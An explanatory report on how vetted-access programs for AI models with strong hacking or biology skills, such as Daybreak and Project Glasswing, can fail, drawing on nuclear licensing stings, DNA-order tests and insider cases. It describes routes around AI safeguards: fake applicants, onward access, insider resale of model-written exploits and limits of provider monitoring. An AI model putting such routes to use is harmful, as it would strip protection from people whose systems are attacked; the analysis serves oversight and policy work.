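# How partner-vetting programs for hazardous AI capabilities can fail

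## How partner vetting works and where it can break

Partner vetting means giving a hazardous tool only to organizations or people whose identity and purpose have been checked. The provider holds the tool and decides who gets it, and a partner is an organization or person the provider approves. Governments and companies have long vetted access to dangerous pathogens, software that breaks into computer networks, and advance notice of security flaws. In 2026, AI companies began doing the same for models they judged too good at hacking, and in some cases at biology, to release to everyone without heavy restrictions.

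Providers vet partners because much cybersecurity work is dual-use, meaning the same action can protect or harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which launched the company's program, gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". Both a programmer who wants to fix the flaws and an intruder who wants to exploit them might ask that, and a filter strict enough to stop the intruder would also stop the programmer. So the provider also considers who the user is, whom they work for, and what they have permission to test. If satisfied, it lifts some of the restrictions. This makes security work much easier, but a mistake about the person then affects every request they make.

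### The AI programs in late 2026

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, and Anthropic followed in April with Project Glasswing. Glasswing gives its members access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model whose coding skill also made it very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's program takes applications from individuals and companies, while Anthropic chose Glasswing's first members itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. These organizations use the model through Anthropic's own interface or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

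When Anthropic enlarged the group in June, it chose organizations for which it said a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That standard selects organizations for how much they have to defend rather than for careful staff or well-run networks. Anthropic separately required each new partner to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

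Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program, which does take applications. In October it reorganized the program into three access tiers, each a level of approval that unlocks a given set of capabilities. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the company's public models block most cybersecurity work. Approved teams get models that block less of it, and every tier includes Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to the model Glasswing started with.

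OpenAI's program now goes by the name Daybreak. In August the company split it into two tiers, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with lighter safeguards, for jobs such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specially for security research, including the writing of exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw to break in. Individuals can apply for Blue. Red is for businesses, with a few exceptions. By late November OpenAI's help page set out the main models like this:

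| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
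| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue approval has made less difference as the general models have grown stronger. On the newest models, Blue customers get the same safeguards as everyone else.

The last row of the table is in effect a third tier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a selected group of Red customers on November 5, 2026. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that the rest of the Red customers would get it over the following weeks. OpenAI's researchers used the model to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of those vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability "Critical" on its own risk scale, a step up from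 the "High" it gave GPT-5.6 Cyber (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical*, 2026). A Critical model with suitable tools and access can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across several well-protected systems, with no human directing each step. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) gave this explanation when GPT-6 Astra, a general model, became the first to receive the rating.

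Google's own program, Fairwind, offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual guardrails on cybersecurity work. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced the program as limited access for governments and trusted partners.

Daybreak covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic has the nearest equivalent for biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the biology blocks on its public model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless questions, but kept dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology blocked. Anthropic limits its more capable model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to vetted organizations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as its strongest for both cybersecurity and life-sciences research, available through its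 "verification programs".

### What approval unlocks

Two kinds of safeguard limit an ordinary user's access to a model's full hacking skill. Automatic filters screen requests and can block them, and the model's own training leads it to refuse. In August, Blue access removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but left the trained refusals in place. Red access provided a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

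OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test of how often a model complies with advanced hacking requests, such as getting past login checks, chaining several exploits together, or turning an ordinary account on a machine into one with full control. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, complied with 57.3%, a rate that security researchers had complained about. In one example that OpenAI published, the request was for a complete program to get around the password store on Apple computers and read a browser's saved cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, and the other three set-ups refused.

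Blue approval changes almost nothing for this class of request, but once OpenAI approves a Red application, the public loses whatever protection the refusals gave.

The test does not measure how good the answers were, and the two models were much closer in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at turning known flaws into exploits on the ExploitGym benchmark, but Sol with Blue access did better on ExploitBench, a harder benchmark, under the standard limits. In August, Red customers mostly gained a model that would use abilities the public model already had.

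GPT-6 Cyber adds skill, scoring 48.5% on ExploitGym against 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny. But vetting does not control access to every dangerous model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI also rates Critical, is broadly deployed. Members of the public and Red customers can both use Astra, with different safeguards.

### One partner from application to removal

Hospitals hire a hypothetical sixty-person firm to break into their networks and report the weak points. The firm wants access to Daybreak Red, and to GPT-6 Cyber in particular. OpenAI's help pages describe most of the steps it would take to get that access.

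An administrator at the firm submits the application. OpenAI may ask about the organization, its security skills, the work it wants to do and the workspace it will use. The first weakness is that much of this information is self-reported, so a front company can write a better application than a small, honest firm with no track record on paper.

The provider then checks the applicant's identity and purpose, in the AI industry's version of the know-your-customer check that banks use to verify who a customer is. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. It also asks for legal attestations, in which the applicant vouches for its own conduct. Documents can establish who the firm is, but they are much weaker evidence of what it will do next year. The check can result in false acceptance, which admits an applicant the provider should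 have refused, or false rejection, which shuts out one it should have admitted. The verification process can also malfunction. OpenAI reports that it corrected a technical fault in its process, withdrew Blue access from the affected individual accounts and told their owners to reapply. It does not say how many accounts were affected or make clear whether any of their owners should have been refused.

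Our firm passes and gets its credentials. For companies, OpenAI may verify the organization as a whole and leave the firm's own administrators to switch Daybreak on for particular employees and projects. OpenAI may therefore not have checked a tester who joined last month. If that tester misuses the access or passes it on, he is an insider, the hardest case for any vetting scheme because his approval is genuine. Credentials can also reach people nobody approved, as happened when outsiders got access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI has tightened this step by checking a customer's security set-up before turning on GPT-6 Cyber and by requiring direct connections to the model to come from approved network addresses. People who hold Blue access as individuals need a physical security key whose secret cannot be copied to another device. These measures make credentials harder to steal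 but do not address misuse by an approved user.

Once the firm starts work, it may test only systems that it owns or has explicit permission to test, and it may not resell its access or build it into products for outsiders. If a tester points the model at a hospital, the hospital's consent would be recorded in a contract, but the model has only the information the tester provides. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope researchers set. This training helps keep the model from leaving that scope on its own, but it helps much less when a researcher sets the wrong scope. Perhaps more often, the firm would exceed its permission gradually, first by testing one extra system and then by working for a client who hadn't signed. This slow widening of uses or users beyond those first approved is called scope creep.

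The ban on passing access along has an official exception. A separate partner program lets companies such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco build the models into security products and services for their own customers, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. For managed services, OpenAI wants the partner's trained staff to operate the models and give the customer only the results. The exception is meant to help organizations such as hospitals and water companies, most of which have no exploit researchers to name on an application. It also creates onward access, meaning use of the tool by or for people the provider never checked.

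OpenAI monitors the firm while it works and still blocks some requests, since even Red access does not remove every safeguard. Monitoring is supposed to catch what the admission check missed, but the problem that led to vetting remains, because an authorized attack on a hospital and a criminal one can look identical from the provider's side. A reviewer who knows that the firm passed its checks also has a reason to interpret an ambiguous session charitably. The amount of data available for review depends partly on retention, which OpenAI handles separately from Daybreak approval.

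Finally, the provider should revoke access when the reasons for granting it no longer hold. OpenAI withdraws an individual's approval if their account loses its advanced security settings or its last qualifying key, and the person must then verify their identity again with no guarantee of success. A computer can easily check conditions like these. At a partner firm, a new owner, a change of clients or the departure of the one manager who read every contract would affect the risk more, but would not show up in an account's login settings. Revocation can also come too late because any exploits the firm has already made stay on its machines.

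### The older schemes

Most of these failures have precedents outside AI. The US Federal Select Agent Program controls select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that only registered laboratories and cleared people may legally hold. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture register and inspect the laboratories, and the FBI screens the people who will have access.

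Penetration-testing software simulates attacks so that a company can find its security weaknesses. Sellers such as Fortra, which makes the widely used program Cobalt Strike, screen buyers themselves before granting a licence.

The Microsoft Active Protections Program controls access to information. Microsoft decides which security vendors qualify and tells them about flaws in its products shortly before it publishes the fixes, so that the vendors' customers are protected from the day the fixes come out.

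Exploit brokers and spyware companies sell tools for breaking into phones and computers, mostly to government agencies. The seller vets the customer, and in some countries, such as Israel, the state must also license the export.

Older programs are a good comparison for a hosted AI model, one that runs on computers belonging to the provider or its cloud hosts, in how they depend on people. In every one of these schemes, somebody judges a partner's purpose in advance and then relies on that partner's staff, locks and honesty. Lessons from older programs about wrongly admitted partners, insiders and careless partners should therefore carry over fairly well. The select agent rules are stricter in one respect, since they require clearance for each person with access, while an AI company may check only their employer.

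Vetting for pathogens and licensed software is a poorer guide to withdrawing access, because laboratories and buyers hold the pathogen or software themselves. A Glasswing or Daybreak partner doesn't hold a copy of the model. It sends requests and gets answers, so the provider can monitor the traffic, change the safeguards or close the account remotely. But the provider can't take back answers it has already sent. An exploit written by GPT-6 Cyber is a file like any that a broker sells, and it keeps working after the account is closed, until someone fixes the flaw.

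Access to a hosted model is also less specific than what older vetting programs grant. A select agent registration covers particular organisms, and an early warning from Microsoft concerns particular flaws. A user with an approved account can use the model to produce new exploits for almost any software, so the provider cannot know exactly which exploits it is making possible when it approves the account.

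The organizations that do the vetting also have different interests. The FBI earns nothing when a laboratory worker passes. OpenAI wants to sell to the customers it vets, and Shao describes cybersecurity as a market the company sees as important for growing its business sales. In this respect, Daybreak is more like the software licences and the spyware trade than the pathogen program.

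## Errors in deciding whom to admit

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses radioactive materials in the United States, wants to know three things about an applicant: who they are, whether they have a legitimate need for the material, and whether they will handle it safely and securely. NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* gave this list after undercover investigators had obtained a licence for a company that did not exist. Every partner-vetting program has to answer the same three questions, and good evidence for answering one can be nearly useless for answering another.

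### Which evidence answers which question

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts AI tools trained on biological data, such as models that design proteins, into four risk levels and proposes checks on who may use them. It was published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Anyone may use a level 1 tool, such as one that predicts whether two proteins will interact. At level 2, the provider confirms an email address or phone number and some affiliation with a relevant institution. Level 3 also requires a video call or government ID, along with signs that the person belongs to the scientific community, such as publications. A level 4 tool might be a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data. Its users need a specific project, which the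 provider verifies by checking funding documents or contacting someone else at the institution.

Those rules apply when a provider hands over the whole model. If the provider instead hosts the model and only answers queries, it can apply the checks from one level down, because it can still monitor use and keep its guardrails in place.

Almost all of these checks concern identity and need. The only one that addresses conduct is a training module on preventing misuse, "if available". To control conduct, the framework otherwise relies on licence terms and on oversight after admission. A scientist who had a real post and grant but intended misuse would pass the checks at every level.

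The US select agent program examines people's conduct more closely. Before anyone may handle a listed pathogen or toxin, the FBI checks their fingerprints and details against government records in a security risk assessment. Federal law excludes people convicted of a serious crime or under indictment for one, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, and anyone dishonorably discharged from the armed forces. It also excludes people who are in the country unlawfully and, unless they are permanent residents, citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. Clearance lapses after a few years, and the FBI then repeats the assessment. For the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, the laboratory must also judge each person's suitability before granting access and keep reviewing it.

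| Question | NTI framework | Select agent program |
|---|---|---|
| Is the applicant who they say they are? | Email, phone and affiliation; at higher levels a call or identity document | Fingerprints and personal records |
| Do they have a legitimate need? | Scientific record, stated reason; at the top level a documented project | The laboratory's registration for particular agents and work |
| Will they behave? | Training module, if one exists | Legal exclusions; for Tier 1, the laboratory's suitability review |

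A records check finds only people who have come to the attention of the police, the courts or the immigration service, so it misses first offenders. The suitability review is the only item in the table that involves asking colleagues and managers what they have noticed lately, and it works only if the applicant has such people and they answer honestly. A company applying for access to a hacking model may have neither a criminal record nor anyone independent to ask. Confirming an applicant's identity can also be easier than the rest of the vetting, as it is when a spyware seller vets a government agency.

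Carter and Butchello warn that the usual signs of an applicant's legitimacy favor people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several of the experts they interviewed asked for flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, rather than an automated check, to weigh the evidence. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, so capable defenders outside the supported regions are excluded before anyone looks at their evidence.

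### A worked example

In an invented example, 10,000 people apply to a program and 20 of them are malicious. The program's check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the others.

| | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 20 malicious applicants | 2 | 18 |
| 9,980 legitimate applicants | 9,481 | 499 |

The check reduced the share of malicious people from one in 500 among applicants to about one in 4,700 among those admitted. But only 18 of the 517 people it refused were malicious. Malicious applicants are so rare that even a small error rate among honest applicants leads to far more refusals of honest people than of malicious ones.

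Stricter vetting can keep out more malicious applicants, but it can also refuse more legitimate ones. Suppose the provider now refuses anyone without a public track record, and that this catches 95% of malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 15% of legitimate ones. It then admits one malicious applicant instead of two, but refuses 1,497 legitimate applicants instead of 499. That might be justified for a model that can break into well-protected systems unaided, although some of the additional 998 legitimate applicants refused would have used the access to fix flaws.

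Reducing one error usually increases the other because legitimate and malicious applicants look similar in their applications. An honest freelancer with a new company and no publications resembles a front for a criminal group, and front companies have bought hacking tools before. A stricter admission standard therefore excludes more applicants of both kinds. To reduce both errors at once, the provider needs evidence that better distinguishes the two groups, such as findings from an office visit, and gathering it takes time and money.

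The example also assumes that everyone applies once. If a malicious applicant can return under new names, with an independent 10% chance each time, seven attempts give better than even odds of getting in. In August 2026, Daybreak's verification allowed no retries or appeals. By November, according to OpenAI's help page, the process might offer a second attempt. A retry helps an honest applicant whose document failed to scan, but one who lacks the kind of record the check requires will probably fail again. A retry also gives an impostor another chance. OpenAI doesn't explain the checks behind a refusal, which limits what an impostor can learn from it but leaves honest applicants to guess what they should correct.

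Providers hear about wrongful rejections much more often than wrongful acceptances, because some rejected applicants complain, while those who should not have been admitted have every reason to keep quiet. A provider that adjusts its checks in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them. One way to find false acceptances before they do harm is to submit fake applications that should be rejected.

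### Fake companies and radioactive materials

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has run three such operations against the controls on radioactive materials. Industrial gauges and other ordinary equipment contain radioactive material that someone could collect for a "dirty bomb", which uses conventional explosives to scatter it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues some of the licences for these materials, and states that have agreements with it issue the rest through their own programs.

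For the first test described in *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), investigators incorporated two companies that existed only on paper and sent nearly identical applications to NRC and to one of the states. An NRC examiner telephoned to ask for corrections, including a promise that the company would return its machines to its office before moving them to a new construction site. The company had no office, but the investigators faxed the promise and NRC accepted it. The licence arrived about four weeks after the application. NRC's guidance contained 12 criteria for checking that an applicant would use the material as intended, but examiners could skip these steps if they saw nothing suspicious, so an impostor who seemed legitimate could avoid them.

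In the state, the examiner said she would visit the company's office and storage facilities before granting a licence. The investigators withdrew.

They then altered the NRC licence to show no limit on quantity, and two suppliers offered to sell them the machines. One supplier said it did not confirm its customers' licence terms with NRC. Together the machines would have held enough material to reach category 3 on an international danger scale, where category 1 is the worst. After GAO reported the results on June 1, 2007, NRC suspended its licensing program and, by June 12, had issued further screening criteria to help examiners decide when to meet or visit a new applicant.

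By the second test, in 2015, NRC and the states were visiting unknown applicants, so the investigators leased vacant premises for three fictitious companies. They did not try to make the premises look like working businesses. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that two of the applications failed, largely because of scrutiny during the visits. The officials found no proper safety equipment and, according to GAO's briefing slides, could not verify the applicants' references or work history. At the third company, the official accepted the investigators' assurances and handed over the licence at the end of the visit. The state later concluded that the official had not followed all of its procedures. The investigators used the licence and an altered copy to obtain commitments from two suppliers for a combined amount that fell into category 2.

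Visits clearly helped, but one official undid the benefit by taking a pleasant applicant's word for things. The state revoked the licence. The NRC told the states to stop presuming that applicants were acting in good faith, and gave its own and the states' staff more training. In 2019 it clarified who counts as an unknown applicant and required regulators to visit all such applicants in person.

The third operation bypassed the licensing check. According to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, GAO set up five shell companies in four states from 2020 and gave them websites and counterfeit licences. Two sellers accepted the forgeries, while a third order failed because someone recognized that the licence was fake. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that the investigators paid for the two orders and refused the shipments on delivery. GAO recommended that NRC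 immediately require sellers to confirm category 3 licences with the regulator, and make the licences harder to forge.

NRC agreed that sellers should verify licences and drafted a rule, but it failed in March 2024 when the commissioners split 2 to 2. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) found that NRC had not carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2012, and had stopped work on nearly all of those 11 after the vote. As of March 2026, both 2022 recommendations remained open. A supplier had told investigators in 2007 that it did not confirm licences, and almost nineteen years later NRC still did not require suppliers to do so for these quantities.

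Five real applications are far too few to estimate how often a fake company gets through, but they show where vetting failed. Some of these failures carry over to AI better than others. A hosted model's provider keeps its own record of who has approval, so an applicant can't get in by showing it an altered certificate. But an AI company could just as easily make criteria optional, accept a promise in place of a fact, or have a reviewer who skips steps.

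### Disguised orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order often check both the customer and the requested sequence. In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested both checks at once. Esvelt (2024), who led the work, told the US Senate that the team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval. Thirty-six shipped DNA, enough in total to make the virus three times over. The person placing the orders used a pseudonym, had no connection with influenza research and lied about their employer.

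The Genetic Literacy Project (2024) reports that the organization named on the orders did no laboratory experiments and that the delivery address was an office with no laboratory space, which were also warning signs. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that promotes screening, did little better than other suppliers. Of those tested, 12 of 13 members shipped the orders, compared with 24 of 25 nonmembers. Only one company recognized a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

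The researchers concluded, as quoted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, that nearly all the screening then in use failed against "lightly disguised orders". Because the orders were disguised, it is hard to say how bad the customer checks were on their own. Carter and Butchello note that suppliers usually ask for much more, often including a biosafety officer's signature, when a sequence matches a known pathogen or toxin. A supplier that doesn't recognize the sequence has no reason to ask for more, so most of the 36 suppliers probably gave a dangerous order the light customer check meant for harmless ones.

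Any program with access tiers can vet people too lightly if it underestimates what a model can do. OpenAI can justify a lighter check for Daybreak Blue than for Red because Blue access unlocks less. If a Blue model can do more than OpenAI thinks, that check will be too light.

After the test, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) planned a broader one for 2024 and 2025. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes varying the customers' attributes and the sequences' risk, and observing how suppliers follow up. That design could distinguish a failure to recognize the order from a failure to question the customer. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, gives an anecdote in *How to secure the DNA supply chain*. Its staff had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to their coworking office, and nobody asked them anything.

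### The Daybreak Blue verification fault

There is much less public evidence about errors in the AI programs. The main error a company has admitted is the verification fault that led OpenAI to withdraw Blue access from some individual accounts. By August 2026, OpenAI had described the fault on its help page and called it the company's own error. It promised to review new applications from the owners of those accounts under the current rules but did not guarantee approval. Customers whose access had not changed did not have to verify themselves again.

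The decision to remove access suggests that the fault let people in without a valid check, because a fault that only turned honest applicants away would have left OpenAI no approvals to withdraw. Some of the account owners may have been eligible but held approvals that OpenAI could no longer vouch for. If the affected accounts resembled the applicants in the worked example, nearly all of them belonged to legitimate users.

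OpenAI hasn't disclosed the number of accounts, the cause of the fault, or how long the owners kept their access. It also hasn't said whether anyone used the access for harm or how many owners failed the second time, which would be the best available estimate of false acceptances. The same help page still had none of this in November.

The consequences were probably limited, since Blue access barely changed how often GPT-5.6 Sol complied with advanced hacking requests in August. The same fault in the checks for Daybreak Red would have been far more serious, because the specialized Red model complied with almost all such requests. OpenAI has reported no such fault in the separate process for companies.

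### The government as gatekeeper

In June 2026 the US government began to take part in these decisions. An executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asked officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking skills. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to "other trusted partners", and would work with the government to select those partners. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing. The legal journal Just Security pointed out that the order never defines a trusted partner or says how long the early access lasts.

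Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access* (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer. Nationality is a poor guide to whether someone needs a hacking model or will use it responsibly. It may also be hard to check, since a provider that has vetted a company doesn't necessarily know each employee's citizenship. That could be why American customers lost access too.

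On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a limited group. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, says the group includes more than a hundred companies and institutions, many with ties to Project Glasswing. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on risks but did not describe them. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version of Mythos, stayed offline, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

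OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the same day to about 20 customers. AsiaOne reported that the Trump administration had approved them. OpenAI gave a milder account in its announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It said that it was limiting the release at the government's request and had told the government which partners were participating. If the government only received a list of customers, it may not have had the veto that approving each one would give it.

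These restrictions did not last long. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and OpenAI got the go-ahead for a broad launch on July 8. The government's role in choosing partners seems to have lasted longer. In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those decisions themselves, through Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases.

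The administration finalized its framework in August. It did not publish the framework, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), companies that the White House had left out of its meetings did not know what the framework contained, and it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners. By September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America.

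The government may be worth involving because its agencies can search criminal and intelligence records that a company cannot, and they do not profit from approving applicants. The June order also directs them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including these models where appropriate. Applications from these organizations can easily look weak to a private provider.

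An official can favor or punish an applicant for reasons unrelated to security. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of the administration, describes a hypothetical case in which the administration admits one political party's national committee before an election and refuses the other's. If the rules were unpublished, outsiders would struggle to detect such favoritism. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that appointees were choosing company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system."

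Secrecy makes a check harder to game. In 2007, GAO's investigators found nearly everything they needed for their fake application on NRC's own website. But because NRC and the states had written procedures, investigators could also identify the steps examiners had skipped, and regulators could correct those omissions. A company left off the White House's list cannot tell whether officials doubted its identity, need or conduct, or never considered it.

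## Approved people and companies that leak or sell

An insider who leaks or sells may have told the truth during vetting, unlike GAO's investigators, who got their radioactive-materials licences by lying on the applications. The insider may have deserved the approval and changed afterwards because of debt, illness, a grudge or a good offer. No check at entry can find a motive that doesn't exist yet, and approval often lasts for years.

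Insiders are also hard to notice once they start leaking or selling. An intruder on a computer network usually has to do something odd, such as logging in from a strange machine or opening files that the stolen account never used. An exploit developer who steals an exploit opens a file he already uses for work, and does something unusual only when he leaks or sells the copy, where his employer can't watch.

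### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

For about three years Peter Williams, an Australian executive at a US defense contractor, stole hacking tools from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he took eight "cyber-exploit components" that his employer meant to sell only to the US government and select allies. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release.

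The department named neither company. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, based largely on court filings, identifies the employer as L3Harris Trenchant and the buyer as Operation Zero. Trenchant, an L3Harris subsidiary, finds flaws in phones and software and writes exploits for Western intelligence agencies. Operation Zero buys and resells exploits and advertises the Russian government as a customer.

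On paper, Williams was a very safe hire. He had served in the Australian air force reserves and worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency, where he helped test equipment before it could go on classified networks. In 2016 he joined one of the firms that later became Trenchant. He first wrote to Operation Zero in April 2022, under a false name, so any screening from when he joined was about six years old by then.

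He negotiated $240,000 for the first tool, with more to follow once the Russians confirmed that it worked. In November 2023 he agreed to sell another for $2 million. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* describes written contracts that also provided periodic payments for "follow-on support". According to Zero Day, this could mean supplying a new version of an exploit after the software's maker fixed the original flaw. Under the contracts he was to receive more than $4 million in cryptocurrency. He collected about $1.3 million, less than the $2.25 million or more that Trenchant paid him over the same years.

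Trenchant kept the tools on a network with no connection to the internet. That protects files from outsiders, but Williams had "super user" access, which let him see everything on the network, including the logs of who had done what. He copied the code onto a portable device.

Trenchant learned of the leak in October 2024, when the FBI told the company that some of its products had reached a foreign broker. Trenchant had recently made Williams its general manager, two and a half years after he first approached the Russians, and it now had him oversee the internal investigation. Williams suspended a developer, whom the company later fired. Colleagues told the developer that Trenchant suspected him of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser. He told the news site TechCrunch that he had worked only on iPhones and had no access to any Chrome exploits, and Lawfare reports that he called himself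 "a scapegoat".

Meanwhile, Williams discovered that a broker in South Korea was reselling some of the code he had sold to the Russians, but he kept selling. In June 2025 he signed a $500,000 contract for the eighth tool, and he sent the tool days before he met FBI agents. At that meeting he described how an insider might get code off the network without setting off an alarm. When he met the agents again on August 6, they confronted him with receipts for the cryptocurrency payments, copies of his contracts and evidence of his anonymous email accounts. He confessed, and Trenchant fired him the same day.

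Williams told the court that he had suffered from depression and anxiety since early 2020, and his brother described financial pressure. His wife had noticed the change and suggested that he step back from some of his responsibilities. Prosecutors blamed greed, and listed about $1.3 million of spending on cars, jewelry, holidays and the down payment on a $1.5 million house in Washington. Both explanations involve pressures or desires that grew after Trenchant's predecessor hired him. His lawyer said that he had sold only the tools he thought "least likely to create harm", which suggests that a person with that much access can persuade himself he is being selective. The lawyer also said that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that any government would get the tools.

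Williams admitted that he had cost his employer $35 million. Zero Day reported that in May 2026 the court set restitution at $10 million, on top of the $1.3 million he had already agreed to give up. The harm to people whose devices the tools could break into is harder to measure. The US Treasury sanctioned the broker, Operation Zero, and its owner on the day Williams was sentenced, and The Stack's *L3Harris manager sold 8 hacking tools made for US* quotes the Treasury's finding that Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools "to at least one unauthorized user".

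Williams's case may also be linked to Coruna, an iPhone-hacking kit that Google's researchers followed through 2025. Help Net Security's *Coruna* traces the kit from a customer of a surveillance company to suspected Russian spies targeting Ukrainians, and then to fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*. Williams's sales are suspected of putting the kit into Russian hands, but neither his plea nor his sentence confirms this.

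The obvious remedy is a two-person rule, which requires a second approved person to take part in sensitive acts such as copying an exploit off a secure network. This would have forced Williams to recruit an accomplice or deceive a colleague eight times. Keeping the logs away from the people whose activity they record would also have made it harder for him to know what investigators might see. The case gives good reason to expect both measures to help, but it is a single case in which neither was in place, so it can't show how often they succeed. A second person's approval protects much less when that person reports to the one asking for it, and by the end nearly everyone at Trenchant reported to Williams. Investigations also need to be independent of the people they might implicate, which happened here only because the FBI started its own.

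A hosted AI model provides some of that separation automatically. A senior administrator at a company with Daybreak access could turn on the model for himself and sell the exploits it wrote. But OpenAI would hold the record of his account's requests, and he could not put himself in charge of reviewing it. OpenAI could still have trouble recognizing the theft, because the account is meant for requesting exploits.

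### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In 2001 someone killed people in the United States by mailing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist at Fort Detrick in Maryland who worked on anthrax vaccines. If so, the attacker was an insider whose job gave him the spores, the skill and a reason to be in the laboratory at any hour. Like Williams, he helped with the investigation, as an early scientific adviser. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no jury weighed the evidence.

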